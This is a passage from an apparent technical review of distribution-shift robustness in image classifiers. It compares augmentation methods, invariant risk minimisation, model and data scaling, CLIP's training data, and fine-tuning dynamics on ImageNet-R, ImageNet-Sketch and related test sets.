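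Small-scale results were a poor guide to which version of PAR would work best on ImageNet-Sketch, where the plain version scored highest. On CIFAR-10, a version with a more powerful patch classifier had the highest average (66.5%). On PACS, applying the penalty to the second layer worked best, though that version had done worse on CIFAR-10 (62.9%) than using no penalty. The penalty strength used for MNIST was also too high for ImageNet.

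Extra data augmentation raised PAR's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 13.06% to 14.94%, a gain nearly twice that from the PAR penalty itself.

### AugMix and DeepAugment

AugMix, a data augmentation method that Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds each altered training image in stages. It applies several random chains of simple operations to a photograph, such as shifting it or reducing its number of colours. It then averages the results with random weights and blends the average with the original:

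x_mix = m·x + (1 − m) Σ wᵢ chainᵢ(x)

Here *m* and the weights wᵢ are random, and the weights sum to 1. Blending keeps the object recognisable even when one chain distorts it badly. AugMix also adds a loss term that penalises the network for giving different predictions for the original and two such blends.

AugMix cut the average error of standard networks on CIFAR-10-C from just under 30% to about 12.5%.

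Hendrycks and colleagues later tested AugMix on ImageNet-R, along with a new method called DeepAugment. DeepAugment passes each training photograph through an image-to-image network, such as one built to compress or sharpen images, while randomly changing the network, for example by setting some weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output is a distorted picture of the same object. Two such networks produce two distorted copies of the training set, and the classifier trains on both copies and the originals.

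The next table compares ResNet-50s trained with different kinds of augmentation. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor, and style transfer repaints photographs in the style of artworks. The last column is the mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C, which is the model's error on each corruption as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over all corruptions.

| Augmentation | ImageNet-200 error | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-R errors removed | ImageNet-C mCE |
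|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 63.9% | – | 76.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 3% | 68.3 |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 8% | 69.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 8% | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 10% | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 17% | 53.6 |

The combined method lowers ImageNet-R error by 10.7 points and leaves error on ordinary photographs almost unchanged, so the smaller gap between the two is a real improvement, unlike the one from adversarial training. On a larger network, ResNeXt-101, the method also cuts ImageNet-R error, from 57.5% to 47.9%.

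AugMix helped less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 even when the test images were corrupted photographs rather than renditions. It lowered mCE by 15% relative to a plain network on ImageNet-C, but removed more than half of the errors on CIFAR-10-C. The difference remains when we count only the errors that corruption adds, which excludes the many mistakes that ImageNet networks make on clean photographs and that AugMix is not designed to fix. In the results of Taori and colleagues, corruption lowered accuracy by an average of 34.5 points for a plain ResNet-50 and 26.8 points for one trained with AugMix. AugMix therefore reduced the loss by 23%, compared with roughly 70% on CIFAR-10-C if error on clean images there is about 6%.

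DeepAugment is weaker evidence on whether methods carry over from small images to ImageNet, because Hendrycks and colleagues developed it on ImageNet. Their further tests suggest why it helps. Distortions from the compression network alone gave an ImageNet-R error of 58.5%, and those from the sharpening network alone gave 60.3%. A small untrained network with random weights did better than either, at 57.6%. Varied damage to a photograph's texture seems to be enough to help, even if the result doesn't resemble real paintings or toys.

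### The dispute over synthetic and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues circulated an early version of their study in 2019, before ImageNet-R existed. They found that methods that protected networks against synthetic shifts often gave little or no protection against natural ones. If so, success on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C would be weak evidence of success on sketches or photographs from a new source.

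Hendrycks and colleagues responded with ImageNet-R, whose images are unaltered. AugMix and DeepAugment, which alter training images synthetically, both clearly helped on it. The team called this clear evidence against the hypothesis that robustness methods "cannot help with natural distribution shifts". That hypothesis is stronger than the claim Taori and colleagues made, because their word "often" leaves room for exceptions.

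Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the new models to their own tests and confirmed the exception. On ImageNet-R, the combined method had an effective robustness (accuracy above the line) of 10.2 points with a ResNet-50 and 11.2 with a ResNeXt-101. But DeepAugment had no such advantage on ImageNet-V2 or on ObjectNet's household objects. On ImageNet-V2, the ResNet-50 with both methods was 0.1 points below the line.

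The two groups' results are consistent if we account for what each shift changes. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50s on four natural shifts.

| Test images | Main change | No augmentation | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | texture and style | 63.9% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 53.2% |
| Real Blurry Images | sharpness | 58.7% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 51.7% |
| French storefronts | architecture and shop design | 56.7% | 55.4% | 59.1% | not reported |
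| ImageNet-A | photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 failed on them | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 96.1% |

Augmentation scrambles texture and fine detail, so it helps most when those are what change. French shops have ordinary photographic textures but different buildings, and blurring or recolouring photographs of North American shops can't teach a network what French ones look like. DeepAugment even made errors on French shops slightly more common. On the clothing photographs in DeepFashion Remixed, AugMix raised the average score under shift from 55.1 to 57.3, but it also raised the score on familiar photographs from 77.6 to 80.4, so the improvement under shift was about what better ordinary performance would predict.

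Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, allows a closer comparison because ImageNet-C includes artificial blur. The combined method cut the average error on artificial blur from 65% to 45%, removing 31% of the errors. It removed 12% of the errors on real blur. The methods ranked similarly on both, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' use of synthetic corruptions to compare methods. However, the results on artificial blur would have led a researcher to expect a much larger gain on real blur than the method achieved.

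Even the ranking of methods can change when the shift is a change of style. Training with speckle noise improved the ImageNet-C score slightly more than style transfer did, but style transfer removed three times as many errors on ImageNet-R. ImageNet-C includes several kinds of noise, which favours a network trained on noise, but such training helps little with images of tattoos or embroidery.

### Matching the augmentation to the shift

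In *Models Out Of Line* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues tried to determine more precisely when such methods help. They used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies correspond to broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies to fine detail.

Researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks with no augmentation, with AugMix or with Gaussian noise. The networks were more accurate when the altered training images and the test images had similar mixes of frequencies. Networks trained with AugMix did better on low-contrast and blurred images, while those trained with Gaussian noise did better on noisy images.

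The ImageNet-C results of Hendrycks and colleagues follow the same pattern, with speckle noise in place of Gaussian noise. Lower scores are better, on a scale where AlexNet's error is 100.

| Corruption | No augmentation | Speckle noise | AugMix | DeepAugment | DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 51 | 67 | 49 | 46 |
| Defocus blur | 75 | 70 | 64 | 59 | 50 |
| Motion blur | 78 | 77 | 59 | 65 | 50 |
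| Contrast | 71 | 70 | 57 | 61 | 48 |

Training on noise helps much more than AugMix on noisy images and much less on blur and contrast. For these corruptions, the differences go in the same direction as on CIFAR-10. In the table, DeepAugment is stronger on noise and AugMix is stronger on motion blur, which may explain why combining them works so well.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also studied pruning, using several procedures to remove between 50% and 95% of the weights from three CIFAR-10 network designs. The effect on robustness depended on the design, the procedure and the corruption. One procedure, which searches for a useful subset of a network's initial random weights, made networks more robust to high-frequency corruptions such as noise. For some of these corruptions, the pruned networks with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on the corrupted images, the reverse of the usual trend.

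They did not repeat the pruning experiments on ImageNet. Their ImageNet tests used existing models, including 28 standard ones, five from a leaderboard for corruption robustness and 33 versions of CLIP. These tests included ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but they can't show whether pruning would help on either dataset.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did apply a way of predicting robustness to ImageNet. A Fourier transform breaks an image into waves, each with a strength (its amplitude) and a position (its phase). Phase holds most of the information about edges and shapes, so a person can usually still recognise a photograph after its amplitudes have changed. The researchers replaced one photograph's amplitudes with another's in 100 small steps and recorded how soon the network's classification changed.

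| Shifted test set | Models | R² for ordinary accuracy | R² for resistance to amplitude changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10 networks without augmentation | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet models other than CLIP | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet models other than CLIP | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet models other than CLIP | 0.61 | 0.83 |

Ordinary accuracy was the better predictor for new photographs at both scales (CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2), while resistance to amplitude changes was better for renditions and sketches. Someone with only CIFAR-10.1 results would therefore have chosen the wrong predictor for drawings. The kind of shift, rather than the scale, probably explains the difference. But these are correlations across existing models, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found no measure that was best on every shift.

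### Methods meant to ignore misleading clues

Another group of methods aims to make a network rely only on clues that work in every setting. The usual demonstration is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019 alongside one such method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM).

The task is to say whether a digit is below 5. The experimenters flip 25% of the labels at random, so a network that judges perfectly by shape can reach only 75% accuracy. They also colour each digit red or green. Colour matches the label in 80% of one group of training images and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test images. A network that relies on colour therefore beats one that relies on shape during training, but does much worse than guessing on the test images.

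IRM looks for a clue whose reliability is the same in every training group. For each group *e*, it adds a penalty to the ordinary loss R_e:

Σ_e [R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w·f)/dw)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1

The number *w* scales the network's outputs up or down. If the derivative is zero, no small change in the network's confidence would improve its predictions for that group. A network that relies on colour cannot have a zero derivative for both groups, because it should be 80% confident in one and 90% confident in the other. A network that relies on shape can, because shape is right 75% of the time in both groups.

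Ordinary training reached about 17% accuracy on the test images, while IRM reached about 67%, not far below the 75% limit. Few methods tested on ImageNet-R have improved accuracy by close to 50 points.

In their 2020 DomainBed study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested how far such results extend. They used Colored MNIST and several collections of larger images, including PACS and Office-Home, which contain sketches or clip art. They tuned ordinary training as carefully as the specialised methods. According to Taori and colleagues' summary, ordinary training matched or outperformed the eight methods it was compared with.

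How researchers choose settings such as λ is part of the explanation. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them using only images from the training groups, IRM and ordinary training both averaged about 52% on Colored MNIST. IRM led by roughly ten points only when they chose settings using images from the test group, which a user facing an unknown shift would not have. The advantage was therefore fragile even on small images, so scale alone doesn't explain why it disappeared.

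Colored MNIST is also an extreme shift because it reverses the link between colour and label, whereas black-and-white sketches only remove colour. A network that judged Colored MNIST digits entirely by colour would score 10% with the colours reversed but about 50% with no colour, so removing colour would leave a method like IRM much less error to correct.

These results are not direct tests on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. DomainBed's collections have their own classes and training images, and the 204 ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues compared included no methods of this type. IRM would also be awkward to apply to ImageNet because it needs training images sorted into groups in which the misleading clues vary, which ImageNet doesn't have.

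The more recent *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) deals with misleading clues on ImageNet without needing groups. It uses a language model to list recognisable parts of each object, such as a bird's wings and beak, and a segmentation model to find those parts in photographs. It then fine-tunes classifiers to base their predictions more on these parts and less on the background. The fine-tuning used only 1,500 photographs, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. The table shows the average change in accuracy over four models.

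| Test set | Classes used in fine-tuning (points) | Other classes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| ImageNet-A | +7.3 | +8.0 |
| ObjectNet | +6.1 | +6.5 |
| ImageNet-R | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +2.4 | +0.8 |

The gains are largest on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects in awkward or unusual settings. Elisha and colleagues expected smaller gains on renditions and sketches because these often have little background to mislead a network. The gains on renditions and sketches are also much smaller for classes left out of the fine-tuning, but those on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are not. Part of the benefit on renditions and sketches may therefore come from learning about particular objects, while learning to ignore backgrounds seems to help with any object.

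Augmentation shows nearly the opposite pattern. AugMix and DeepAugment helped on ImageNet-R but barely helped on ImageNet-A. A small-scale test of whether a model ignores a misleading background is therefore a better guide to results on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-Sketch, even if the method itself scales well.

### Recent methods at one scale or the other

Some new methods are still published with results only on small images. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) evaluates its method on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Judging by AugMix, a gain on these sets is a reasonable sign that the method will help on ImageNet-C, but a poor guide to how much it will help on ImageNet-R. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) covers datasets from TinyImageNet to the full ImageNet, including ImageNet-R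 and ImageNet-Sketch. Its smallest images show ImageNet classes, so it does not test whether a CIFAR-10 result carries over to ImageNet.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, study the early layers that PAR was designed to change. They trained linear probes on different layers of ImageNet ResNet-50s and compared the probes' accuracy on clean and corrupted photographs. AugMix narrowed this accuracy gap in the deeper layers but barely changed it in the early ones. In a ResNet-18, corruption disturbed early-layer features least near the start of training, and the features became more sensitive to it as training continued.

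The simplest remedy is to freeze the early layers partway through training and keep training the rest. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Returning the early layers to a saved earlier state, then training them slowly, raised it to 43.1%, and adding a stronger training recipe brought it to 46.5%. These classification tests all use corrupted photographs. ImageNet-Sketch would be a natural next test, because early layers respond mainly to edges and texture, which also differ most between photographs and sketches.

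## Larger models and larger training sets

The training methods above change how a network learns from a fixed set of photographs, whereas moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, or from ImageNet to web data, usually changes both the size of the network and the amount of training data. A bigger network trained on the same photographs makes somewhat fewer mistakes on renditions. More training data can remove over half of those mistakes or almost none, depending on what the data contains.

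### Bigger networks, same data

Hendrycks and colleagues compared networks of different sizes that had all learned from ImageNet alone.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet-200 error | ImageNet-R error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.5 million | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 25.0 million | 7.1% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 6.8% | 58.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 88 million | 6.2% | 57.5% |

ResNet-152 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, and its error rate on ImageNet-R is 5.2 points lower, a relative reduction of 8%. This difference is far larger than the variation between training runs. Increasing model size further seems to help less. A narrower version of ResNeXt-101 had an ImageNet-R error of 58.0%, only half a point worse than the version in the table.

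The larger networks also classify ordinary photographs more accurately, so their gains on renditions are roughly what we would expect from the accuracy line, at least in direction. These gains are not evidence of effective robustness (accuracy above that line). The same is true of CIFAR-10 networks, which stay close to one line whatever their size.

Some additions to a network raise its accuracy on photographs but lower it on renditions. Squeeze-and-excitation modules, which reweight a network's features, reduced the narrower ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-200 from 6.8% to 5.9% but increased its error on ImageNet-R from 58.0% to 59.6%.

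Larger models also do better on corrupted photographs. In a separate set of runs, the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C was 80.6 for a ResNet-50, 74.0 for a ResNet-152 and 68.5 for a ResNet-500. But larger models did not do markedly better on the clothing photographs in DeepFashion Remixed.

### More data, with and without renditions

ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet, with about 14 million labelled images in some 21,000 classes. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on it barely changed the network's ImageNet-R error. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a ResNeXt-101 that had first learned to predict the hashtags of about a billion Instagram images and then trained on ImageNet. The next table compares the two kinds of pretraining and also shows results for the ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix combined. Lower figures are better.

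| Network | ImageNet-200 error | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-A error | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 97.8% | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0% | 62.8% | 88.6% | 65.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 6.2% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 66.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram pretraining | 4.1% | 24.2% | 54.6% | 51.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 6.1% | 47.9% | 88.5% | 44.5 |

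Instagram pretraining lowered ImageNet-R error by 33.3 points, or 58% of the errors. The supplement by Hendrycks and colleagues gives the improvement as 37.5%, which matches neither figure. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K removed less than 2% of the errors, although it clearly helped on corrupted photographs and on the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A.

The obvious explanation is that the Instagram images included renditions. ImageNet largely excludes renditions, but people post many on Instagram, and there is no reason to think the training set excluded them. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this model without examining the model's training images.

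The other columns fit this explanation, since augmentation did better than a billion extra images on corrupted photographs but far worse on renditions. However, the Instagram set was also about 70 times the size of ImageNet-21K, and the network was larger. The network also gained a lot on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs, so it learned more from the extra data than how to recognise artwork.

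In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) separately varied the amount of data, training length and network size. They pretrained networks on subsets of ImageNet-21K with 1 million to 13 million images, for 112,000 to 1.12 million steps, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The larger network was a ResNet-101x3, three times as wide as an ordinary ResNet-101.

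Moving from the smallest dataset and shortest training run to the largest and longest cut this network's errors on shifted test sets by 20% to 30%. The effects of data and training length depended on each other. With less than the full 13 million images, the longest training gave worse results than a run of 457,000 steps, probably because the network overfitted. Replacing a ResNet-50 with the ResNet-101x3 cut errors by 5% to 20%, and the benefit generally grew with more data and longer training. A comparison of model sizes on a small dataset may therefore underestimate how much a larger model helps on a large one.

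These test sets contained new photographs, video frames and corrupted images, so the percentages don't apply to renditions. Djolonga and colleagues also built a synthetic test set that varies an object's size, position and rotation. Networks became less sensitive to all three as they and their training sets grew. The usual MNIST rotation test, which uses a small network, is therefore likely to overstate how sensitive a large network is to rotation.

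### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, released in 2021, was much more accurate on renditions than models trained on ImageNet. Unlike those models, it learned from 400 million captioned web images, using a contrastive loss that rewarded matching each image to its own caption instead of to others. It also classified images using written prompts, as described earlier.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated which of these differences mattered. To isolate the effect of captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. The class name appeared in this text for 94% of these images.

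They trained one ResNet-50 on these images with captions and CLIP's loss, and another with ordinary class labels. The caption-trained model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. The label-trained model was more accurate (48.7% on ImageNet), but both followed roughly the same lines relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the shifted test sets, so learning from language had not added effective robustness. Starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but still gave no effective robustness.

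Fang and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, keeping the web images and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. They first trained a vision transformer on the images alone with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label.

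| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then class labels found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model had nearly the same effective robustness as CLIP, and both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet. The choice of prompts did not explain CLIP's advantage either, based on tests of over a hundred variations. Some variations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy on ordinary images, and mixing in random guesses would have the same effect. Self-supervised models trained on ImageNet with several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.

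The remaining explanation was the choice of training images. Their number can't explain the robustness by itself, because earlier work had found that training on a random subset lowers a model's accuracy but keeps it on the same trend line. Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to a more diverse training distribution, although they did not identify which images were responsible.

*Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) disputes part of this. It compares CLIP's loss with ordinary classification on the same web collections, again with labels found by searching the captions. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than the CLIP-style models on two collections, but always less robust on YFCC. The loss function can therefore affect robustness even when the images come from the same source.

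The two studies may disagree on YFCC because searching for labels discards most of the images. Fang and colleagues' classifier had already learned from all 15 million images through SimCLR, while a classifier that learns only from the labelled images has a smaller and different training set.

Feuer and colleagues also showed how much image selection matters. A CLIP-style model trained on 2 million random YFCC images reached 11.9% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 5.4% under shift. Another, trained on 2.2 million images whose captions matched a list of class names, reached 16.7% and 10.8%. This supports the view that data is central, but it also shows that the training distribution depends partly on how researchers filter the images.

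Most controlled comparisons of this kind use models with low accuracy because training a full CLIP is so expensive. Feuer and colleagues also found that trends among low-accuracy models may not continue among high-accuracy ones once the loss function changes. Small CLIP experiments therefore need the same caution as CIFAR-10 experiments, even though they use images that look like ImageNet's.

### Removing similar images

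If CLIP's training images explain its robustness, the reason might be that they include the test images or very similar pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

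The similarity of two images here is the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors from a trained CLIP model. A model trained on LAION classified about 35% of sketches correctly when the closest training image was quite different (a similarity of 0.38), and up to 69% when the training set contained a duplicate. That gap alone doesn't prove that the duplicates helped, since popular drawings of common objects may also be easier to recognise.

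To test the effect directly, they removed the similar images and trained again. The starting point was a version of LAION without its many internal duplicates, combined with ImageNet's training set, for a total of 201 million images. For each test image *t*, they deleted every web image *x* for which

s(t, x) > max s(t, z), taken over all ImageNet training images z

where s is the similarity. After this step, no web image resembled a test sketch more closely than the best match in ImageNet did. They then trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on what was left.

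| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Similar to any of six ImageNet test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

The six test sets in the last row are ImageNet's validation set, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. Removing images for either ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R also lowered accuracy on the other, as we would expect since the two sets share drawings.

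The losses were modest. On the accuracy line, a model trained only on ImageNet that scores 68.3% on ordinary photographs would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The CLIP model trained without sketch-like images still scored 44.8%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that near matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage, and that the scale and diversity of its data helped it learn more general features.

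But the researchers acknowledged a limitation of this method. It removed dog sketches that closely resembled a test sketch, for example, but left many sketches of other things. The model could still learn from those what drawings look like in general and combine this with what it had learned about dogs from photographs.

### Removing the whole style

In their 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the style itself from the training data. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of these to train classifiers to sort the unlabelled images. They set the confidence threshold so that 98% of accepted images were classified correctly. This produced the set of 57 million natural images described earlier and a separate set of 16 million renditions.

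According to the classifiers, at least 6.4% of the images that remained in the earlier experiment after similar ones were removed were renditions.

In the new experiment, a separate CLIP ViT-B/32 was trained on each of several sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on five photographic test sets and on the seven rendition sets mentioned earlier. The averages in the last column exclude the misplaced test images.

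| Training images | Photographic test sets | Rendition sets | Rendition sets, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by about half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The natural-only set also lacks ambiguous images, such as collages, but their absence can't be the main reason for the fall, because adding back only the clear renditions restored the lost accuracy (second row).

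Training set size made little difference to this comparison. Both models improved with more data, but from 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained on natural images consistently had about 0.4 times the accuracy of its web-trained counterpart on most of the cleaned rendition sets. This pattern may not hold for sets of several billion images, though the results show no sign of it ending.

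Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. But adding a small number of renditions improved that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of natural images.

The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible. CLIP's training data does not seem to need close copies of the test sketches, but it does need to include drawings. It is still unclear whether those drawings must show the same kind of object, or whether training on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs is enough for CLIP to recognise a sketch of a dog.

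### When the test sets stop being a shift

These results strengthen the earlier doubt about whether ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are a distribution shift for web-trained models. LAION without internal duplicates contains about 16 million renditions by the strict count, 12 times the total number of images in ImageNet's training set. A web-trained model's high score on these test sets mainly shows that it has learned to recognise renditions, and gives little evidence of how it would handle a style it had never seen.

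The next table lists some results from 2020 to 2023. "Zero-shot" means the model compared images with written class names and had no further training on ImageNet.

| Model | Training images | Evaluation | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | standard classifier | 76.1% | not reported | 36.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet | standard classifier | 79.3% | not reported | 42.5% |
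| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion from Instagram, then ImageNet | fine-tuned | 82.2% | not reported | 75.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 400 million from the web | zero-shot | 63.4% | 42.3% | 69.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (open version) | 413 million from LAION | zero-shot | 62.9% | 49.4% | 73.5% |

OpenAI's CLIP scores 13 points lower than the ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs but 33 points higher on renditions. The two versions of CLIP have the same design, similar amounts of data and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but they differ by 7 points on ImageNet-Sketch. A likely reason is that their training images came from different sources. All these models are small by present standards. Larger ones can score higher, but their scores would be just as hard to interpret without knowing what was in the training data.

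A small-scale trend is harder to check on a large model when the training set may already include images like those in the shifted test set. Suppose that confidence falls with shift in CIFAR-10 networks, but CLIP is about as confident on ImageNet-R as on photographs. The trend may not hold at scale, or ImageNet-R may not be a shift for CLIP. Testing an ImageNet-trained network, or a CLIP model trained only on natural images, would avoid this ambiguity.

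### Where pretraining helps

Web pretraining helps more with some shifts than with others. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. It measured the effective robustness of the second group relative to the first.

Some pretrained models were far above the line on ImageNet-Sketch, but on ImageNet-V2 the best was only 1.8 points above it. A lack of scale is unlikely to explain the small gap on ImageNet-V2, because the pretrained group included a billion-parameter model trained on 2 billion captioned images.

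Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data, but does not correct biases within that data. They prove a simple version of this for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. If the training inputs vary only in some directions, gradient descent ends at the weights

w = w\* + (the part of the starting weights at right angles to all training inputs)

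where w\* depends only on the training data. The starting weights, which come from pretraining or from chance, therefore affect predictions only for inputs that vary in new directions.

In an invented example, a classifier has one feature for surface shading and another for drawn outlines. The outline feature is zero in every training photograph, so training never changes its weight. Training sets the shading weight to 3. One copy starts with an outline weight of −0.5 by chance, and another starts with a weight of 2 from pretraining.

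| Test image of the positive class | Shading | Outlines | Confidence, random start | Confidence, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Drawing | 0 | 1 | 38% | 88% |

The two copies make the same predictions on every photograph but different predictions on drawings. In a deep network, photographs and drawings are less cleanly separated, because fine-tuning on photographs also changes features the network uses for drawings.

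To test the idea on real networks, they altered ImageNet in four ways and compared fine-tuned vision transformers with one trained from scratch. Two of the shifts introduced nothing that was absent from the training data. In one, half of the training images had a colour tint that matched their class, while the tints in the test set were random. In the other, classes that were common in training were rare in the test set, and vice versa. Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness to either shift. It helped substantially with the other two, which introduced tints that never appeared in training or upside-down images.

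They then split natural test sets in a similar way. For each test set, they trained a classifier to tell its images from ImageNet's and used it to estimate how likely each image was to appear in either set. They counted an image as new if it was less than a fifth as likely to appear in ImageNet as in the shifted set. Pretraining helped much more on the new images in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R than on those that resembled ImageNet. It made little difference to either group in ImageNet-V2.

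Another reason pretraining might help most on the most sketch-like sketches is that some of the pretrained models had probably already been trained on many drawings. Their pretraining data included Instagram images and LAION-2B, a larger LAION collection. Their better results on sketches may therefore come partly from those drawings rather than from better extrapolation from photographs. The upside-down images are better evidence for extrapolation, since the web contains few inverted photographs.

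Many MNIST experiments study misleading clues rather than unfamiliar inputs. Colored MNIST, for example, introduces no new colours or digits at test time, so pretraining should help little there, even if it works well on ImageNet-Sketch.

An experiment on recognising blond hair in photographs of faces supports this. In the training set, 24% of women but only 2% of men had blond hair. Fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model on the full training set gave very little effective robustness, while fine-tuning it on 64 images gave high accuracy and high robustness. Half of those images were edited copies in which only the hair colour had changed, so no other feature could predict the label.

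### What happens during fine-tuning

Many pretrained models are fine-tuned on ImageNet, which can undo part of the robustness they gained from pretraining. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tracked fine-tuning on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they started with networks pretrained on ImageNet or larger datasets and tested them on CIFAR-10.1 after every pass through the data. For ImageNet, they started with networks pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images, and tested them on ImageNet-V2.

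In both cases, effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked partway through and then disappeared. Networks that started from random weights never had much effective robustness. Larger pretrained networks had higher peaks at both scales. The trend therefore has the same shape and direction in both cases, at least for these two mild shifts to new photographs.

This pattern carries over only in part to renditions. When Andreassen and colleagues tested the same JFT-pretrained network on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, effective robustness again peaked and then declined during fine-tuning, but some remained at the end. They did not test ImageNet-Sketch. The difference fits the theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on photographs determines how a model treats other photographs but preserves some of its earlier behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. JFT may also have contained renditions,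 which would produce the same difference.

Accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images continued to rise while effective robustness fell, because the shifted accuracy predicted by the line rose faster than the actual shifted accuracy. Stopping at the peak of effective robustness would give a network with higher effective robustness but lower accuracy on both test sets.

The partly trained networks made different mistakes from ordinary ones. All the standard ImageNet models in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the validation images. The best of the effectively robust networks got about 10% of these right, or 237 images. Andreassen and colleagues looked through all 237 and saw no pattern. These correct answers violate the assumption, used to explain the accuracy line, that a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong.

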